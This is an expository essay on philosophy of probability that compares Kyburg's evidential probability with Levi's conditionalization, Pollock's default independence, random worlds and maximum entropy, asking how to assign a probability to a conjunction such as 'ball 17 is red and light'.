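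Levi had a partial answer, because his direct inference starts from the chances of outcomes on a kind of trial, such as picking a Swede at random, and not from proportions in a population. If somebody picks Petersen in this way, the relevant chance may well be 0.9. But most people we want to know about haven't reached us through a random draw. Kyburg (2022), in *Levi, Petersen, and Direct Inference*, praised the precision with which Levi had set out these issues, but he thought a puzzle remained. Knowledge of chances and knowledge of frequencies can sometimes combine to yield new knowledge of chances, and his example was again Petersen, drawn at random from among Swedes. (The article dates from 1983, and 2022 is the year of its online posting.)

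### A bet now and a bet later

Levi bases his case for conditionalization on how a rational person should treat two kinds of bet. One is the *conditional*, or *called-off*, bet. For example, suppose someone offers the agent a ticket that pays a dollar if ball 17 is light and red, and nothing if it is light but not red. If the ball isn't light, the seller refunds the price.

A called-off ticket with price r is worth exactly as much as two ordinary tickets, one that pays a dollar if S and T are both true and one that pays r if T is false. So for an agent with point probabilities, the fair price satisfies

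r = P(S and T) + r × (1 − P(T)),

and therefore r = P(S and T) / P(T). If she knew that 45 of the 100 balls were both red and light, the fair price would be 0.45/0.6, or 75 cents. Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1989), in *Against Conditionalization*, credit Frank Ramsey with the first proof that someone who departs from this ratio can be led into a sure loss.

In the other kind of bet, the agent first learns that the ball is light and then buys an ordinary ticket on red. The arithmetic of called-off bets does not fix her price for this ticket. Bacchus and his co-authors therefore treat called-off bets as part of the "static repertoire of betting", in which everything happens at one instant. A claim about how prices should change as information arrives goes further, and they think the attempts to justify it fail.

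In *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, Levi (2002) explained why he wanted the called-off bet to have the same price as the bet made after learning that the ball is light. He relied on the Sure Thing Principle, the principle that a possibility shouldn't affect a choice if the payoff would be the same whatever one chose. In the called-off bet, "the ball isn't light" is such a possibility, because buyers and non-buyers end up with the same money. If it made no difference to the choice while it was open, Levi saw no reason for the choice to change once the agent ruled it out by learning that the ball is light.

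In Levi's theory, an agent has both a set of full beliefs and a *confirmational commitment*, a standard for deciding which probabilities each possible set of beliefs would support. Levi required that an agent treat the called-off bet and the later bet alike under any single commitment. He didn't require people to always conditionalize over time, so an agent who has good reason to change her commitment may depart from her old conditional probabilities.

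This makes the reply from *Against Conditionalization* weaker than it looks. Kyburg's rules are a fixed commitment, the same for everyone. They already determine what the agent should think if she learns that ball 17 is light, so we can compare that answer with her price for the called-off bet without waiting to see whether she learns it.

Bacchus and his co-authors also questioned betting arguments in general. A calm bettor who has to tie up money until a bet is settled will want some return on it, so the prices she offers for tickets on S and on "not S" will add up to less than a dollar. And if someone forces her to post odds and accept every bet, coherent odds protect her against a clever opponent but needn't express what she believes. If her interval for S is [0.3, 0.4] but hardly anyone bets against S, she might sensibly offer even money. These are fair objections to treating posted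 odds as a measure of belief, but they are in tension with Kyburg's use of certain loss to defend his own limits on what a ticket is worth.

### A black ball from an unknown urn

Levi's 2002 paper gives a sharper example. Urn C contains 90 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn D contains 10 black and 90 white. A blindfolded person draws a ball from one of the urns, and nobody knows how the urn was chosen. The ball is a "winner" if it is a black ball from C or a white ball from D. In either urn, 90% of the balls are winners, so the probability of drawing a winner is 0.9.

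Smith then sees that the ball is black, so it is a winner if and only if the urn is C. Among draws that produce a black ball, the frequency of winners could be anywhere in [0, 1], because it depends on how often people use urn C. Since this interval contains 0.9, the probability of a winner is still 0.9 on Kyburg's rules, and the probability that the urn is C must therefore be 0.9 too. That probability was [0, 1] before the draw, so seeing one black ball has taken Smith from total ignorance about the urn to a precise and confident opinion.

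If urn C has a prior probability of c, conditionalization gives it a new probability of

0.9c / (0.9c + 0.1(1 − c)).

This is 0.9 only when c is 0.5. If c could be anything from 0 to 1, so could the result. Kyburg's answer agrees with conditionalization when Smith has good enough information about the choice of urn:

| Known share of draws that use urn C | Conditionalization | Kyburg's rules |
|---|---|---|
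| Exactly 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Between 10% and 40% | [0.5, 0.86] | [0.5, 0.86] |
| Between 10% and 90% | [0.5, 0.99] | 0.9 |
| Nothing known | [0, 1] | 0.9 |

Levi called the last row "something for nothing". Kyburg's number does have a basis, because someone who always guesses C after a black ball and D after a white one will be right 90% of the time, whichever urns people use. But the 90% is guaranteed only across all draws. If everyone always used urn D, every guess after a black ball would be wrong.

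A small change to the urns makes the problem worse. Suppose somebody repaints five of the ten black balls in urn D green. A green ball loses, so 90% of the balls in each urn are still winners, and Kyburg's rules still give C a probability of 0.9 after a black ball and D a probability of 0.9 after a white one. Smith would need a prior of 1/3 for urn C to get the first answer by conditionalization and 1/2 to get the second, and no ordinary probability function has both values.

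Smith can also lose money by using both. Suppose he plays 100 separate games without hearing the results. After every black ball he sells four dollar tickets on urn C at 90 cents each, and after every white ball he sells three on urn D at the same price. If the urn is C each time, he typically loses 40 cents on each of 90 black balls and gains $2.70 on each of ten white ones, for a net loss of $9. If the urn is D each time, he typically gains $3.60 on each of five black balls and loses 30 cents on each of 90 white ones, again for a net loss of $9. Any mixture of the two urns has the same average result. Each trade is within the limits Kyburg's theory sets.

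This result seems more damaging than Levi's original case. With the original urns, a prior of 0.5 fits both of Smith's answers, and he has no guaranteed average loss.

### What Kyburg gave up and what he kept

Kyburg answered Levi in 1980. He rejected conditionalization as a general rule and kept direct inference. On his view, when an agent's body of knowledge grows, she should look again for the right reference class, and she need not give special weight to what she would previously have paid for a called-off bet. Conditionalization is correct where she knows the joint frequencies it requires, as in the first row of the table.

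Levi didn't expect his objection to move Kyburg. He wrote that someone who has already given up the rule that accepted statements can be freely conjoined is "not likely to be daunted by this point".

Kyburg had another reason for not making conditionalization the only way to learn. A Bayesian can represent knowing S by giving it a probability of 1, and conditionalizing on evidence that entails S raises its probability to 1. But evidence in science rarely entails a hypothesis, and Kyburg wanted to describe how people come to accept one anyway. He overstated the point in *Knowledge and Uncertainty* when he wrote that conditionalizing doesn't raise the probability of S to 1 unless it was 1 already.

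Kyburg did keep some of the multiplication rule. If S, T and "S and T" all draw on the same reference class, we can choose values from their intervals that obey the rule, such as 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for the urn. To see why, suppose the agent learns T. Her new probability for S comes either from the members of the class that have T or from the whole class, and from the whole class only when its interval lies inside the other one. Either way, every value in the new interval is a frequency that S might have among the Ts, and multiplying it by the matching frequency of T gives a possible joint frequency.

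This result concerns one piece of evidence at a time. It doesn't show that the same values work for everything she might learn, and in the green-ball case they can't.

Kyburg's more general claim is that, under mild constraints, for any finite set of statements some ordinary probability function fits all his intervals. Bacchus and his co-authors found this reassuring, because an agent who has to post odds can use that function to protect herself without leaving her intervals. But they admitted that they knew of no persuasive argument that rational belief *must* allow such a function.

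The guarantee covers only one body of knowledge at a time, a limit Kyburg stated right after the result. Once the agent learns E, there may be no ordinary probability function that fits her old intervals and, when conditionalized on E, also fits her new ones. Kyburg concluded that classical conditionalization "is not the only way of updating probabilities".

### Why fitting the intervals is a weak requirement

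Levi also thought that probabilities are often indeterminate, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, he represented an agent's belief state as a set of probability functions. The set is nonempty and contains every weighted average of its members. When the agent learns something, she conditionalizes each function separately. We can derive an interval for any statement from this set, whereas Kyburg assigns an interval to each statement directly. The encyclopedia notes that we can't always interpret Kyburg's intervals as a set of functions.

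Another of Levi's urn examples shows the difference. A fair coin decides between two urns. Heads means urn A, with 90 red balls and 10 blue. Tails means urn B, which holds either 90 red, 1 white and 9 blue balls or 80 red, 1 white and 19 blue. Jones knows that the coin landed tails. Kyburg's rules choose a class for each color separately:

| Color | All trials | Trials with tails | Kyburg's probability |
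|---|---|---|---|
| Red | [0.85, 0.9] | [0.8, 0.9] | [0.85, 0.9] |
| White | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Blue | [0.095, 0.145] | [0.09, 0.19] | [0.095, 0.145] |

(Levi printed 0.195 where the table has 0.145, but the contents of the urns give the lower figure.)

For red and blue, the interval for all trials lies inside the interval for tails, so Jones uses the class of all trials even though he knows that the ball came from urn B. For white, the two figures conflict, so he uses the narrower class of tails trials. An ordinary probability function fits all three results, such as one that assigns 0.87 to red, 0.01 to white and 0.12 to blue.

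But neither possible version of urn B fits the intervals, because the first has too few blue balls (9%) and the second has too few red ones (80%). Jones knows for certain that one of these is the real urn, yet the intervals allow only mixtures of the two. A Levi-style set of probability functions would include both versions.

So the claim that some function fits is fairly weak. It requires only one function, which may be a poor guide to what the agent thinks possible, and a different finite set of statements may need a different function. The intervals may also include values that no fitting function can assign, as when the two conjuncts come from different classes and the lower end of the conjunction's interval falls to 0. And a function that fits now does not determine how to update later, while Levi's agent can update each of her functions.

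Levi's sets also have a drawback, which affects conjunctions. According to the encyclopedia, the average of two functions may not preserve an independence that holds in both. Suppose an agent is certain that color and weight are independent but unsure about the frequencies. One function assigns 0.9 to red, 0.9 to light and 0.81 to both. Another assigns 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01. Their even average assigns 0.5 to red, 0.5 to light and 0.41 to both, but independence would require 0.25 for both. Because Levi requires the set to include such averages, it contains a function that contradicts something the agent is sure of.

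### The mean, the median and the next toss

Teddy Seidenfeld challenged Kyburg on statistical inference, where the agent reasons from a sample. Kyburg conceded that his rules were defective in one case, which concerned the mean and the median.

The mean and the median can give different probabilities for the same statement. Suppose a quantity has a bell-shaped distribution with a known standard deviation of 10 and an unknown center, and a sample of 100 values has a mean and a median of 50. The mean is within 1.96 of the true center in 95% of samples of this size. The median varies more from sample to sample, so it is that close in only about 88% of them. The agent therefore has two exact statistics, 0.95 and 0.88, for the statement "the center is between 48.04 and 51.96". Both concern the same set of samples, so neither class is part of the other, and the shortest cover is [0.88, 0.95].

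A statistician would use the mean and ignore the median, which adds nothing about the center once the mean is known. The rules of specificity and strength don't take this into account. In this example, a narrower reference class still gives the right answer. Among samples whose mean and median coincide, the mean is again within 1.96 of the center 95% of the time, and so is the median, so the rule of specificity removes the 0.88. But few people would think of that class unless they already knew which answer they wanted. This is a real defect in how the rules compare statistics, but it has little to do with conditionalization.

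Kyburg didn't concede Seidenfeld's other case, in which a coin has landed heads in 46 of 100 tosses and the problem is to find the probability of heads on the next toss. By the usual 95% margin of error, the long-run frequency of heads is between about 0.36 and 0.56. If the agent accepts this and has no better information about the coin, direct inference gives heads on the next toss the probability [0.36, 0.56].

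An agent who begins in complete ignorance can't get this answer by conditionalizing. For every number strictly between 0 and 1, her set of probability functions includes one on which the tosses are independent and each has that probability of landing heads. The function that assigns 0.99 to heads at the start still assigns 0.99 to heads on the next toss after 46 heads in 100. Conditionalization doesn't remove this function, even though the observed result was extremely improbable on it. Her interval for the next toss therefore stays as wide as it was, and it would stay that wide even after a million tosses.

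Levi answers that she shouldn't start there. He thinks prior probabilities should be chosen in the context of each inquiry, and that "there is no free lunch". That is reasonable advice for a scientist with some background knowledge. But Kyburg's answer is far more useful to the person with an unfamiliar coin, and it's hard to believe that she has learned nothing from 100 tosses. His answers about the coin and the black ball rest on the same kind of reasoning, however, so anyone who accepts the one about the coin needs a reason to reject the one about the black ball.

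### Which objections affect conjunctions

Levi's objection does not affect the range for a conjunction within one class. Across all probability functions that give red 0.7 and light 0.6, the probability of their conjunction takes every value from 0.3 to 0.6 and no others. Levi and Kyburg can agree on [0.3, 0.6] and disagree only about what the agent should say once she knows that the ball is light. The examples of Petersen, the black ball and the next toss are also about learning.

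The objections bear on whether the conjunction has a range at all. The strength rule keeps the probability for Petersen at 0.9 because the figures for Malmö are vague, and it selects 0.42 from the product class because the count of red, light balls is vague. Someone who finds Levi persuasive about Petersen should therefore refuse the product class for a single ball and stay with [0.3, 0.6], though someone who sides with Kyburg has less reason to refuse it.

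The serious problem for conjunctions comes from choosing a reference class for each statement separately, and it arises even when no new evidence is learned. Suppose a patient can have at most one of three diseases, A, B and C, and belongs to three groups. In the first group 40% have A, in the second 40% have B, and in the third 40% have C. No other frequencies have been counted. At most 60% of the second group can have A, so that group's interval for A is [0, 0.6], which contains 0.4. The third group's interval for A is the same. If the doctor uses only classes of single patients, the patient's probability of having A is therefore 0.4, and by the same reasoning so are the probabilities of B and C.

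These three probabilities of 0.4 add up to 1.2, and no ordinary probability function can fit them, because at most one of the three statements is true. A doctor who paid 40 cents for each of three tickets, each paying a dollar if the patient has the disease named on it, would spend $1.20 and get back at most a dollar. The constraints on Kyburg's guarantee have to exclude this patient, and richness, specificity and strength don't do so by themselves. The doctor would have to check her three answers against one another, and a rule for finding one reference class at a time doesn't include that step.

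## Theories that give the conjunction a single number

The patient's three probabilities added up to 1.2 because the doctor chose a reference class for each disease separately. A theory that uses one probability function for every statement rules out this error, but it must also assign a single number to "ball 17 is red and ball 17 is light", even though the agent knows only that 70% of the balls are red and 60% are light.

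Random worlds and objective Bayesianism both give the conjunction 0.42. So does Pollock's theory, which treats properties as independent until there is evidence that they aren't. The frequency in Kyburg's product class is also 0.42, but that class contains pairs of balls, while these theories use all the ways the urn might be.

### Counting the arrangements

Pollock's argument begins with counting. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, balls 1 to 7 are red, and six of the ten are light. There are 210 ways to choose the six light balls. For exactly four balls to be both red and light, we have to choose four of the seven red balls and two of the three others, and there are 35 × 3 = 105 ways to do that. The other cases work in the same way:

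| Balls that are both | Ways to choose the light balls | Share of all arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35 × 1 = 35 | 17% |
| 4 | 35 × 3 = 105 | 50% |
| 5 | 21 × 3 = 63 | 30% |
| 6 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 3% |

In larger urns with the same proportions, the arrangements crowd more and more closely around an overlap of 42%:

| Balls in the urn | Arrangements within 5 points of 42% | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|
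| 10 | 50% | none |
| 100 | 98.7% | 50% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 86% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

For N balls, the standard deviation of the overlap is

√(0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 / (N − 1)),

which is about 2.3 percentage points for 100 balls and 0.2 for 10,000.

Pollock proved the general result, which holds for any fractions r and s. If a set is large enough, almost every pair of subsets that contain the fractions r and s of its members will have close to the fraction rs of the set's members in common. "Close" can mean within any margin above zero, and "almost every" can mean any share below 100%, provided that the set is large enough.

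### From finite sets to nomic probability

This theorem is about finite sets, but Pollock is interested in what he calls *nomic* probabilities, from the Greek word for law. The nomic probability that a G is an F is the proportion of physically possible Gs that are Fs. A physically possible G is a pair of a possible world that obeys the actual laws of nature and a thing that is a G in that world. If someone tosses a fair coin once and then destroys it, the frequency of heads is 0 or 1, but the nomic probability of heads can still be 0.5.

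There are infinitely many physically possible balls, so nobody can count them. Pollock assumes that proportions among infinite sets obey the usual laws of probability and four further principles, all of which are theorems for finite sets. From these he derives a law of large numbers. If a proportion p of an infinite set has some property, the proportion is close to p in almost all large finite samples from that set. He uses this law to extend the counting result to infinite sets, where it becomes stronger. Among all pairs of properties with nomic probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the proportion with a joint probability within any given margin of 0.42 is exactly 1.

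He then applies a rule he calls the *statistical syllogism*. If c is a G and most Gs are Fs, we have a defeasible reason to believe that c is an F. Here c is the pair of properties "red" and "light", and the Gs are all the pairs of properties with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6. Almost all of these pairs have a joint probability close to 0.42, so we can reasonably expect the same of red and light. Direct inference then gives a probability of 0.42 that ball 17 is both red and light.

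A proportion of 1 still allows exceptions. Pollock compares this to the real numbers, where the proportion of irrationals is plausibly 1 even though infinitely many real numbers are rational. Likewise, there may be infinitely many pairs of strongly linked properties.

The last steps of the argument closely resemble a direct inference, but the individuals are properties instead of balls. This brings back the problem of choosing a class, since the pair red and light also belongs to the much smaller class of pairs of properties that people name and count. Pollock limits the statistical syllogism to *projectible* properties, roughly those we can reasonably generalize about from a sample. But he assumes without argument that his claims about properties meet this condition, and he concedes that nobody has a good analysis of projectibility.

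### When the default gives way

Independence is only a default, so other information can override it. Suppose the agent learns that all the red balls and all the light balls are plastic, and that 80% of the balls in the urn are plastic. Then at least 50% of the balls must be both red and light (0.7 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.5), so 0.42 is impossible. Pollock's rule for such cases assumes independence only among the plastic balls, which gives 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.525.

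A second rule applies when the agent has a frequency for a class between the light balls and all the balls. Suppose instead that every light ball is hollow, 75% of the balls are hollow, and 80% of the hollow balls are red. The agent should then expect 80% of the light balls to be red, which gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the conjunction.

Pollock's example of this second rule gives an impossible result. He supposes that 15% of vertebrates are more than a year old, 80% of vertebrates are fish, and 20% of aquatic animals are more than a year old. He concludes that 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of vertebrates are fish more than a year old, but only 15% of vertebrates are more than a year old. (His rule also requires the intermediate class, aquatic animals, to lie inside the wider class, vertebrates, and many aquatic animals, such as crabs, aren't vertebrates.) Someone who uses default probabilities should therefore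 check the results against the conjunction bounds.

### Random worlds

Bacchus and colleagues proposed their random-worlds method as a replacement for reference classes. A *world*, in their sense, is a complete description of N individuals. It specifies which individuals have each property in the agent's language and which individual each name refers to. The method has four steps:

1. Treat all worlds with N individuals as equally likely.
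2. Discard every world that contradicts what the agent knows.
3. Find the fraction of the remaining worlds in which the statement is true.
4. Since N is usually unknown but large, take the limit of this fraction as N grows.

They read "70% of the balls are red" as "approximately 70%", because exactly 70% would imply that the number of balls is a multiple of ten. They first let N grow, then let the margin of approximation shrink to 0.

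We can check the answer by hand for the urn of ten. There are 210 ways to choose the light balls, and the name "the chosen ball" can refer to any of the ten, which makes 2,100 combinations. The chosen ball is both red and light in

35 × 3 + 105 × 4 + 63 × 5 + 7 × 6 = 882

of them, which is exactly 42%. No urn of ten has 4.2 balls that are both red and light, but that doesn't matter here, because 0.42 is an average over possible urns. Pollock's argument, by contrast, predicts that the frequency itself is close to 0.42, and it needs a large population.

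Bacchus and colleagues proved that if the agent's knowledge divides into two parts that have no properties in common, a conjunct from one part is independent of a conjunct from the other, so the probability of their conjunction is the product of their probabilities. For example, suppose 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, 40% of hospital patients are over 60, and Eric is a hospital patient with jaundice. The probability that he has hepatitis and is over 60 is then 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

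The theorem covers red and light if the balls in the urn are the only things the agent is considering. If she is considering other things too, both of her statistics involve the property of being in the urn, so the theorem doesn't apply. The answer is still 0.42, but showing this requires the method of maximum entropy.

Random worlds doesn't always make properties independent. In another of their examples, 10% of animals are birds and 20% of birds are black. If being black were independent of being a bird, the probability that an animal named Clyde is black would be 0.2. The method gives 0.47, because in nearly all the worlds that fit these two figures, about half of the non-birds are black, and 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47. In the urn example, the properties come out independent because she knows how common each one is among all the balls.

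### Maximum entropy

According to *objective Bayesianism*, as Haenni and colleagues set it out, an agent's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability and fit her evidence, and should otherwise be as equivocal as possible. For a finite language, the most equivocal function is the one with the greatest *entropy*,

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the basic possibilities. Entropy is 0 when one possibility is certain and greatest when all are equally probable.

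Ball 17 has four basic possibilities. If t is the probability that it is both red and light, their probabilities are t, 0.7 − t, 0.6 − t and t − 0.3. Different values of t give different entropies:

| Probability of "red and light" | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.089 |
| 0.36 | 1.246 |
| 0.42 | 1.284 |
| 0.50 | 1.221 |
| 0.60 | 0.898 |

To find the exact maximum, we set the derivative of H with respect to t equal to 0:

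ln(0.7 − t) + ln(0.6 − t) − ln t − ln(t − 0.3) = 0.

This means (0.7 − t)(0.6 − t) = t(t − 0.3). Multiplying out gives 0.42 − 1.3t + t² = t² − 0.3t, so t = 0.42.

Bacchus and colleagues explain why this number matches the earlier ones. With N individuals, the number of worlds with a given set of proportions grows roughly as e^(NH), where H is the entropy of those proportions. In an urn of 1,000 balls, the arrangements with an overlap of 42% outnumber those with an overlap of 50% by about 10²⁷ to 1. Maximizing entropy therefore gives the proportions found in almost all arrangements. The three theories use the same count, so their agreement on 0.42 isn't independent evidence for it.

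### Is any number inside the interval defensible?

Haenni and colleagues point out that one can use evidential probability to find which probability functions fit the evidence. Objective Bayesianism then adds the demand for equivocation. The two theories are closer than they look, and *Evidential Probability and Objective Bayesian Epistemology* (Wheeler and Williamson 2011) draws connections between them. Jon Williamson, the main recent defender of objective Bayesianism, also wrote the chapter *Motivating Objective Bayesianism* (2007) for a volume in Kyburg's honor.

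Suppose Kyburg's agent uses only classes of single balls, so her interval for "red and light" is [0.3, 0.6]. On one reading of Kyburg, no degree of belief inside the interval is defensible, because nothing she knows favors 0.42 over 0.43 or 0.55. He would allow her to pay or accept any price from 30 to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the conjunction is true, but trading at a price doesn't make it her probability.

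Subjective Bayesians would let her adopt any number in the interval as her degree of belief. As *Invariant Equivocation* explains, they agree with objective Bayesians that beliefs should be consistent with the evidence, but the two disagree about what to do when several probability functions are consistent with it. If someone offers her a ticket at 45 cents, an objective Bayesian will tell her not to buy it. A subjective Bayesian will say that it depends on the number she has chosen, and Kyburg will say that either decision is rational.

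Haenni and colleagues defend the demand for equivocation as a form of caution. Extreme degrees of belief tend to lead to risky actions, so an agent shouldn't hold them unless the evidence requires it. But a probability function that is equivocal overall can be extreme about a particular conjunction. Suppose a factory has two backup pumps, each of which fails in 1% of storms, and nobody has recorded how often both fail together. The joint frequency is between 0 and 1%. Maximum entropy gives 0.01 × 0.01, or one storm in 10,000. If the same flooding disables both pumps, both could fail in as many as one storm in 100, and a cautious engineer would plan for that higher rate.

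For ball 17, the interval [0.3, 0.6] includes 0.5, but maximum entropy gives 0.42 because it spreads probability over all four kinds of ball and doesn't treat any single statement specially.

When the frequencies are approximate, the rule has a stranger effect: the agent has to bet as if she knew that one end of a range was the true frequency, even though her evidence for the other end is as good. Suppose she knows only that between 65% and 75% of the balls are red and between 55% and 65% are light. Entropy is greatest at the ends nearest to a half, so under the rule she should believe "red" to degree 0.65, "light" to degree 0.55 and the conjunction to degree 0.3575.

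*Equivocation for the Objective Bayesian* criticizes Williamson's version of the rule for placing objectionable constraints on belief. The paper proposes a rule that starts instead from density functions, which spread belief over a range of values. For instance, someone who spreads her belief evenly over the proportions from 65% to 75% will believe "red" to degree 0.7. That seems more natural, but it means averaging over possible urns, which Kyburg rejected.

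### Equally likely in what sense?

The arguments for 0.42 give every arrangement of the balls equal weight. One could instead give equal weight to every possible size of the overlap. In the urn of ten, the overlap could be 3, 4, 5 or 6 balls. If these four cases are equally likely, the average is 4.5 balls, and the probability of "red and light" is 0.45. In the urn of 100, the whole numbers from 30 to 60 average 45, which also gives 0.45. Two people can both claim to be impartial and still disagree, and the counts of red and light balls don't favor either.

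Giving every arrangement the same weight also prevents the agent from learning about the overlap from a sample. Suppose a warehouse holds a million balls, of which 70% are red and 60% are light. An inspector examines 10,000 of them and finds 7,000 red balls and 6,000 light ones, with every light ball red. The remaining 990,000 balls are still 70% red and 60% light, so if every arrangement of them is equally likely, the expected overlap among them is still 42%. Most people who had seen the sample would instead expect nearly all the other light balls to be red.

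Bacchus and colleagues admitted a failure of this kind in the random-worlds method. If 90% of a sample of birds can fly, the method gives a probability of only 1/2 that a bird outside the sample can fly. They hoped a better way of representing samples would help. They also considered adding to the agent's knowledge a statement that the population probably resembles the sample.

Haenni and colleagues answer a similar objection. Someone who has seen 100 ravens, all black, should expect the next one to be black, but the most equivocal function gives this a probability of a half, even conditional on the first 100 being black. They reply that the observations are also evidence about the frequency of black ravens, which becomes a new constraint on belief. The agent then adopts the most equivocal function that satisfies this constraint, so her degree of belief that the next raven is black is close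 to 1.

The same reply works for the warehouse, but the learning now comes from statistical inference about frequencies. Kyburg's theory also provides this inference, and equivocation adds nothing to it. An objective Bayesian who accepts the reply also gives up conditionalization in such cases, since her new degree of belief differs from her old conditional probability of a half. She then can't use Levi's main objection against Kyburg without qualification.

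Pollock can reply more simply that the inspector's sample is evidence of a connection between color and weight and so defeats the default. This is fair, but it helps only an agent who has such evidence. People often ask about two properties together because they tend to occur together, as when doctors ask about diabetes and high blood pressure or insurers ask about smoking and drinking. An agent who knows only the separate frequencies for such a pair, and not the link, will multiply them and get an answer that is too low.

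### How the answer depends on the language

Changing the vocabulary can change the result. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, a language's only property is "white", and an agent who knows nothing about an object believes to degree 1/2 that it is white. If her language divides "not white" into "red" and "blue", her degree of belief falls to 1/3, although she has learned nothing about the object.

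If the agent's language divides "not red" into "blue" and "green", the conjunction still has a probability of 0.42, because she knows that exactly 30% of the balls are not red, however she names their colors.

Other changes do affect it. Suppose every ball that is both red and light carries either a star or a moon, and no other ball carries either mark. If her language includes the marks, an arrangement with k such balls becomes 2ᵏ arrangements, one for each way of assigning stars and moons. Arrangements with a large overlap therefore count for more. In a large urn, the equation for t becomes

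2(0.7 − t)(0.6 − t) = t(t − 0.3),

and the answer rises from 0.42 to about 0.455. She still has no idea how many balls carry a mark. The conjunction bounds remain 0.3 and 0.6.

Bacchus and colleagues offer several replies to the problem. One is that no method can avoid it, and they cite a proof by Halpern and Daphne Koller that essentially every interesting method of going beyond deduction depends on how one represents a problem. Another is that the choice of vocabulary may express something the agent knows, much as machine learning researchers accept that any system that learns from examples needs some initial bias. The second reply is hard to apply to the stars and moons, because knowing about the marks gives her no reason to expect a larger overlap.

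Kyburg's theory isn't immune either, since whether the conjunction gets 0.42 or a range depends on whether the language provides for pairs.

### Do decisions need a number?

Pollock's main argument for single numbers is practical. In a longer version of his paper, he points out that 300 simple statements can be true or false in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. Nobody can store a probability for each combination, and the probability calculus can't derive them from the few probabilities we know. Since people still make decisions, he argues, they must have some other way of producing the numbers as they need them.

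One of Pollock's examples is the Xian, an imaginary Chinese car. One plant makes 33% of all Xians, and 85% of Xians have power locks. The locks are defective in 30% of the cars that have power locks and come from that plant, but in only 1% of all other Xians. Pollock assumes that coming from the plant and having power locks are independent, so he estimates that 0.33 × 0.85, or about 28%, of Xians meet both conditions. The overall rate of defective locks is then 0.3 × 0.28 + 0.01 × 0.72, or about 9%. He says we couldn't do such a calculation without assuming independence.

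We can't get a single number without a further assumption, but we can get a useful range. Between 18% and 33% of the cars must be from the plant and have power locks, so between about 6% and 11% of all Xians have defective locks. Many buyers would make the same decision anywhere in that range. Calculating the range requires no more stored information than calculating the single number.

His other example is a table with 300 blocks, half of them greasy. Pushing a block's button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove the block, which earns $100 if it works. The arm always succeeds with clean blocks but with only 10% of greasy ones. There are 300 turns. Most people quickly see that they should push each button once. The AI planning programs that Pollock surveyed couldn't solve the problem, and most couldn't even represent it.

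This is a good argument against requiring a complete list of probabilities, but it doesn't show that people need probabilities for conjunctions. The first push of any button succeeds with a probability of 0.55, so its expected profit is 0.55 × $100 − $2 = $53. Expected profits add up even if the outcomes are dependent, as they would be if greasy blocks tended to come in groups, so the expected total for 300 buttons is $15,900.

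Some decisions depend on the probability of a conjunction. An agent who can buy a ticket on "red and light" for 45 cents must buy it or decline, and the interval [0.3, 0.6] doesn't settle which she should do. If she uses 0.42, she has an answer and a reason for it. Kyburg could reply that having to choose doesn't make one choice more rational, and that she can decide on other grounds, such as how much she can afford to lose.

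### Preferring known odds

People often treat a known frequency differently from a guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem about colored marbles from Daniel Ellsberg's work, which we can adapt to the urn. Suppose a second urn holds exactly 42 black balls and 58 white ones. The agent may prefer a ticket on drawing a black ball from it to a ticket on "ball 17 is red and light", and also prefer a ticket on drawing a white ball to a ticket on "ball 17 is not both red and light".

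No single probability fits both preferences if she wants to maximize her expected winnings, because the first requires the probability of "red and light" to be below 0.42 and the second requires it to be above 0.42. An agent with the interval [0.3, 0.6] can explain both preferences, because she knows the odds for the second urn but not for ball 17.

Many experimental subjects choose this way, though according to the encyclopedia, some experiments find the pattern to be rarer than people think. Habit could also explain these choices, without any appeal to intervals. In ordinary life, people who offer bets often know something we don't, so avoiding bets with unknown odds may be a sensible habit. But that wouldn't show that a careful agent should choose this way when nobody could have such an advantage.

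A stronger argument from the same article concerns the difference between indecision and indifference. If the agent is indifferent between the ticket on black and the ticket on "red and light", adding a cent to the prize for black should make her prefer that ticket. If she is undecided, the extra cent may not be enough to give her a preference. Objective Bayesians have to treat her as indifferent. Mark Kaplan, whom the encyclopedia quotes, objected that someone who forces every comparison into precise numbers is "not giving evidence its due".

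Objective Bayesians can reply that an agent with only one number can still know how she got it. If she has counted 42 balls that are both red and light, nothing she learns about the colors of other balls should change her probability for ball 17, but if 0.42 is only a default, a small sample of balls checked for both properties should change it. This reply is reasonable, but then someone else can't tell from the number alone how much she knows.

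### Many conjuncts

A range becomes less useful as the number of conjuncts grows. If ten properties each belong to 90% of the balls in an urn, the range for their conjunction is [0, 0.9], while assuming independence gives 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Someone choosing between machines with hundreds of parts will understandably want a single number.

But the possible error also grows with the number of properties. For two such properties, the range is [0.8, 0.9] and assuming independence gives 0.81, so the estimate can be off by at most nine percentage points. For ten, it can be off by as much as 55.

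Default independence is therefore most reasonable when the agent knows something about how the properties arise. An engineer who knows that a machine's parts come from different suppliers and fail for different reasons has grounds for multiplying their failure probabilities, and those grounds are part of the evidence. Without such knowledge, she can test a sample of complete machines to measure the joint frequency directly.
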